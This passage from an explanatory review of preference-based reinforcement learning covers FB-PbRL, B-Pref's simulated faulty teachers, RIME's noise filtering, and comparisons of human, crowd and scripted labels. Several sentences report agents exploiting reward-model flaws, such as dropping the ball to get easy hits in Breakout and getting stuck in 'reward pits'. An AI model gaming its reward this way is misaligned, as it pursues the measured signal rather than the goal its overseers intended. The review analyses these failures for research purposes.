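Future visits also depend on what the agent does next, so the method, called FB-PbRL, learns a family of policies. Each policy is identified by a list of numbers, z, and each state has a list B of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives approximately the state's reward under the task that z represents. The teacher's comparisons are then needed only to find a z, typically a few hundred numbers, that preferred clips match better than rejected ones do. While B is fixed, this search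 is convex, so it cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. A final stage also adjusts B and the policy.

The survival instinct affects results on D4RL, so the researchers instead used recordings of agents that had explored without a task. The table shows returns with 2,000 scripted comparisons, averaged over four tasks for each simulated body. The maximum return is about 1,000.

| Body | Best of five other methods | FB-PbRL, finding z only | FB-PbRL, with final stage |
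|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

On Quadruped, cutting the budget from 2,000 comparisons to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. The researchers also tested FB-PbRL against reward-free methods that saw the true reward on 10,000 steps, and limited FB-PbRL's comparisons to clips from the same number of steps. FB-PbRL did better than the best of these methods on the cheetah and Quadruped and worse on the walker and the point mass. The other methods did not adjust their representations to the task, so these results do not show that comparisons are as informative as rewards.

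Labels cannot make up for experience that the recordings lack. In the point mass task, where a dot has to reach one of four corners, FB-PbRL scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right, which rarely appears in the recordings. A live agent could have gone there to collect more experience.

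## Simulated teachers and real people

A scripted teacher made the 2,000 comparisons behind FB-PbRL's results, and most of the label counts given so far also come from scripted teachers. Such a program compares clips without error. Researchers use it because experiments need more answers than people can easily provide. Ten runs of a robot-arm task with 20,000 comparisons each would take a person about 270 hours, at the 750 answers an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed for Atari. But a count of scripted comparisons is a good guide to human effort only if people's answers are about as useful as the program's.

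### A teacher with adjustable faults

B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, replaces the perfect teacher with one that has human-like faults. To compare clips A and B, the program goes through four steps:

1. If both clips have a total reward below a threshold, it skips the pair.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks A with probability exp(βS(A)) / (exp(βS(A)) + exp(βS(B))).
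4. With probability ε, it reverses its choice.

The score S(A) is the sum of γ^(H−t) · r over the steps of the clip, where r is the true reward at step t and H is the number of steps. With γ below 1, the teacher gives more weight to later steps. The parameter β controls how random the teacher's choices are. At β = 0 the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as β grows it approaches always picking the clip with the higher score.

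Suppose a simulated walker can earn up to 1 point per step, and each clip lasts 50 steps. In clip A it earns 0.9 per step for 40 steps, then stumbles and earns 0.1 per step for the last ten. In clip B it earns 0.72 on every step. The totals are 37 and 36, so a perfect teacher picks A. A short-sighted teacher with γ = 0.9 puts 65% of the weight on the last ten steps. It scores A at 3.7 and B at 7.2, so it picks B.

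B-Pref sets the thresholds for skips and ties at a tenth of the agent's current average reward per clip. If the walker earns 700 points in 1,000 steps, it averages 35 per clip, and both thresholds are 3.5. The table shows the answers of all six standard teachers, each with at most one fault.

| Teacher | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | No faults | A |
| Random choice | β = 1 | A, with 73% probability |
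| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | B |
| Skipping | Skips if both totals are below 3.5 | A |
| Ties | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than 3.5 | Tie |
| Mistakes | ε = 0.1 | A, with 90% probability |

B-Pref's main measure is the normalised return, the agent's average true return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. For robot arms it uses success rates instead. Its four tasks are walking on two legs, walking on four, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. In all of them the agent receives numerical states and earns some reward at almost every step. Lee and colleagues left out camera images and rare rewards because these cause problems of their own, so the benchmark doesn't cover the conditions that made Montezuma's Revenge hard.

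### What the faults cost

Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and their version of the 2017 method did fairly well with teachers who gave correct answers, including those who skipped pairs or called ties. Both methods often did badly with the teacher who reversed 10% of its answers and the one who chose at random with β = 1. The poor results with the β = 1 teacher are surprising, because the Bradley-Terry formula in the reward model assumes exactly this kind of randomness.

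*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports PEBBLE's scores at several error rates. The perfect-teacher scores come from a separate experiment, apparently with the same budgets. The first two rows show returns, with a maximum of about 1,000, and the others show success rates.

| Task | Comparisons | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 500 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
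| Quadruped, walking | 2,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammering | 20,000 | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

These losses are larger than would be expected from the missing information. A teacher who is right 90% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits per answer, so in principle about twice as many answers could make up for the mistakes. At 80% accuracy, it would take at least 3.6 times as many. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons at a 20% error rate, success at pressing a button rose only from 22% to 26%. The walker's score rose more, from 490 to 656. PEBBLE's reward model treats every answer as correct, so it probably uses much of its capacity to fit the wrong ones.

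On the Quadruped, the teachers that skipped pairs or called ties produced better agents than the perfect teacher. Lee and colleagues didn't test why, but the loss function is a likely explanation. A perfect teacher picks a winner even if the clips' total rewards are 36.01 and 36, and the reward model can then always lower its loss by predicting a bigger difference. A tie trains the model to predict similar totals for the two clips. Skipping removes pairs in which both clips are very poor, where the winner may depend on the robot's chance movements.

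The advantage may depend on the method. Using PEBBLE on the Quadruped, Cheng and colleagues measured returns of 620 with the perfect teacher, 743 with ties and 776 with skips. They saw the same pattern in hammering. With Meta-Reward-Net, a 2022 successor to PEBBLE, the perfect teacher did slightly better than the other two teachers on the Quadruped and clearly better in hammering. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the runs varied widely.

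### Filtering out wrong answers

Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, tries to identify wrong answers by how badly they fit the reward model. The loss on a comparison is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the teacher's answer. If the loss on correct answers never exceeds 0.5, the model assigns every correct answer a probability of at least e^(−0.5) = 0.61. A wrong answer then gets at most 0.39, so its loss is at least 0.93. RIME trains on answers whose loss is below a threshold of this kind, which it recalculates at every update. It adds a margin to the threshold because unfamiliar behaviour can also produce large losses, and it shrinks this margin over time. If p is below 0.001, RIME reverses the answer and trains on the reversed version.

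A filter like this needs a sensible reward model from the start. RIME therefore pretrains the reward model to predict the novelty reward during the exploration stage, before the teacher answers any questions. This also lets the agent keep its value estimates when the questions begin, whereas PEBBLE resets them. On the walker with 30% errors, the filter without pretraining scored 457, only slightly above PEBBLE's 431, while the full method scored 741. In the button task, the filter alone raised success from 22% to 65%, and the full method reached 80%.

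The next table compares RIME with simpler remedies, each added to PEBBLE, when 30% of answers are wrong.

| Method | Walker | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 28% | 4% |
| With mean absolute error | 453 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping the comparisons with the largest losses | 572 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 80% | 59% |

Dropping the worst-fitting comparisons achieves much of the improvement, and on the Quadruped it did about as well as RIME (295 against 301).

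Label smoothing replaces an answer of 1 with 0.95 and an answer of 0 with 0.05. Lee and colleagues also found that it hardly helped. They describe it as following the 2017 and 2018 papers, but those papers adjusted the model's prediction instead of the label. If the model puts one clip ahead by 10 and the teacher picks the other, label smoothing lowers the loss only from 10 to 9.5, while the 2017 correction lowers it to 3. The label smoothing result is therefore weak evidence about how well the original correction works.

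Wrong answers can also reverse the ranking of methods. Averaged over five error rates of up to 30%, SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks that Cheng and colleagues tested. On the walker it scored 211 to PEBBLE's 692, although other researchers had confirmed SURF's advantage over PEBBLE on this task with a perfect teacher. Its pseudo-labels probably repeated the teacher's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to need few labels rely too heavily on the quality of those labels.

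RIME also failed on the walker when 45% of answers were wrong and on the cheetah at 40%, even with ten times as many comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons on the walker, it scored 313 at a 45% error rate, compared with 217 when the answers were random.

A more serious concern is that the filter relies on the reward model being right when it is very confident. An agent that exploits a flaw in its reward model produces clips that the model confidently overrates. If the model predicts a total reward 8 higher for an exploit than for the other clip, it assigns a probability of only 0.0003 to the teacher preferring the other clip. If the teacher does prefer it, RIME would reverse that label and train the model to favor the exploit, unless the model's prediction changes first. Experiments with random mistakes cannot show how often this happens, because they measure only how well the filter removes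 wrong answers.

Several later methods try to depend less on such a filter. *TREND* (2025) adds a few expert demonstrations before and during training. It reports a gain of more than 40% in success at opening a drawer, using labels from a vision-language model, up to 40% of which can be wrong. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) proposes a method that does not need to identify which answers are false. It also criticises another recent approach that creates extra training examples by blending comparisons, because blending spreads wrong answers into the new examples.

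### What people want instead

People's answers differ from a script's in more than their error rate. In the 2017 robot tasks, human answers were no more efficient than scripted ones, except in the ant task. Christiano and colleagues attribute the hopper robot's uneven progress to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

In the 2018 Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning as labellers and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. The contractors made mistakes on 5 to 10% of comparisons. Compared with scripted answers, human answers gave better results only in BeamRider, similar results in most games, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

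The researchers added random errors to the scripted answers to find out how much of this came from mistakes. Error rates of 5 to 10% made little difference in most games but considerably worsened performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes explain part of that failure, but probably not the poor results in Breakout and Pong. The reward models were also less sensitive to mistakes than PEBBLE's was on the Quadruped. This may be because they used the 2017 correction or because the agents also had demonstrations, but the tasks differ in many other ways that could explain it.

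In Breakout and Pong, people prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive.

Rewarding steps towards a goal, as well as the goal itself, is called reward shaping. It can help, as it did in the 2017 Enduro experiment, when people rewarded progress towards overtaking. But it caused problems in games that are hard to explore, where one might expect people to be most useful because they can see which direction looks promising. The labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, and this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

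None of B-Pref's simulated teachers behaves like this. They may make errors or weight the reward unevenly across steps, but their answers are always based on the true reward. If a person values hitting the ball, more of their answers will only train the agent to pursue hits too. The instruction to judge only outcomes was meant to prevent this, but evidently it wasn't enough.

### Crowds and novices

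*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest set of human labels for control tasks. The researchers paid about 100 crowd workers, none of whom had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics, to judge recorded behaviour in 30 tasks. Each worker read a description of the task and five examples that experts had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in comparisons with known expert answers and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. On a task in which a car turns left across a junction, the examples and the filter together raised agreement with experts to 98%. Because the filter selects for agreement, this figure applies only to the labels that were kept and does not show how accurate a typical worker was.

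Yuan and colleagues then trained offline agents with reward models fitted to either crowd or scripted labels. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs. In the first three rows, a score of 100 means expert performance.

| Recordings | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots running and hopping, 9 sets | 82 | 74 | 73 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes, 6 sets | 57 | 59 | 56 |
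| Robot hand, 9 sets | 59 | 53 | 49 |
| Driving, 3 scenarios | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| Breakout | 80 | 3 | 34 |
| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

Crowd labels did about as well as scripted ones on the robots. Almost all of the gap for the robot hand comes from one set of hammering recordings, where results with crowd labels varied enormously between runs. However, the running and hopping recordings come from the same collection in which Li and colleagues found that agents can do well even with wrong rewards. Without a control that uses wrong rewards, the first row is weak evidence that either set of labels was good.

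The driving result is more interesting because a good reward for driving is hard to write. The researchers' own reward combined progress along the road, reaching the goal, collisions, lane changes and several other terms, and they revised it many times. Agents trained on crowd labels succeeded about as often overall as agents trained on that reward. They did better at the left turn (70% against 53%) and worse on the straight road (62% against 71%).

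With 2,000 comparisons per game, crowd labels beat scripted ones in all five Atari games, though only narrowly in Boxing, Enduro and Pong. This seems to contradict the 2018 results for Breakout. The difference may be because an offline agent cannot practise dropping the ball to collect easy hits. The examples and filters may also have kept the workers closer to the intended goal.

Another way to handle a crowd is to estimate how reliable each person is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) builds on a method in which trainers call single actions right or wrong. If a trainer is right with probability C, each net approval multiplies the weight of an action by C/(1 − C). The factor is 4 for a trainer who is right 80% of the time, 1 for one who guesses, and 1/4 for one who is right only 20% of the time. Even a hostile trainer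 therefore provides information. The agent learned faster in most tests, which included simple games and a simulator of blood sugar control in diabetes. But the agent also received the environment's own reward, and the trainers were simulated, so the study offers no direct evidence about how people label.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME and PEBBLE with five novices, all students from unrelated fields. Each student gave 100 comparisons to teach a one-legged hopper to do backflips, with no instruction beyond the goal. Clips from the two methods' agents appeared in mixed order, so the students didn't know which method they were teaching. RIME did far better than PEBBLE and learned to do several backflips in a row.

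The students' answers disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward almost 40% of the time, close to the error rate at which RIME failed with random mistakes. The students were probably better teachers than that figure suggests. The reward came from the 2017 paper, where it produced a less elegant flip than human comparisons did, so some of the "errors" may reflect better judgment. People also tend to disagree most about clips that are nearly equal, where a wrong answer does less damage than randomly reversing an obvious answer.

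There are no comparisons of human and scripted labels on physical robots. The physical trials by Hejna and Sadigh and by Marta and colleagues compared only learning methods.

Seconds per answer can also understate the effort. In the students' test, the labelling took about five minutes, but each student spent about 20 minutes in total because the agents had to train between batches of questions. Uni-RLHF's software avoids the wait by letting people answer while the agent keeps practising. Yuan and colleagues used it to teach a two-legged walker to do repeated front flips with 200 human answers. The program presented 20 new pairs every 10,000 steps and retrained the reward model whenever 50 new answers had arrived. Yuan and colleagues show two successful examples but do not report a success rate or the hours people spent.
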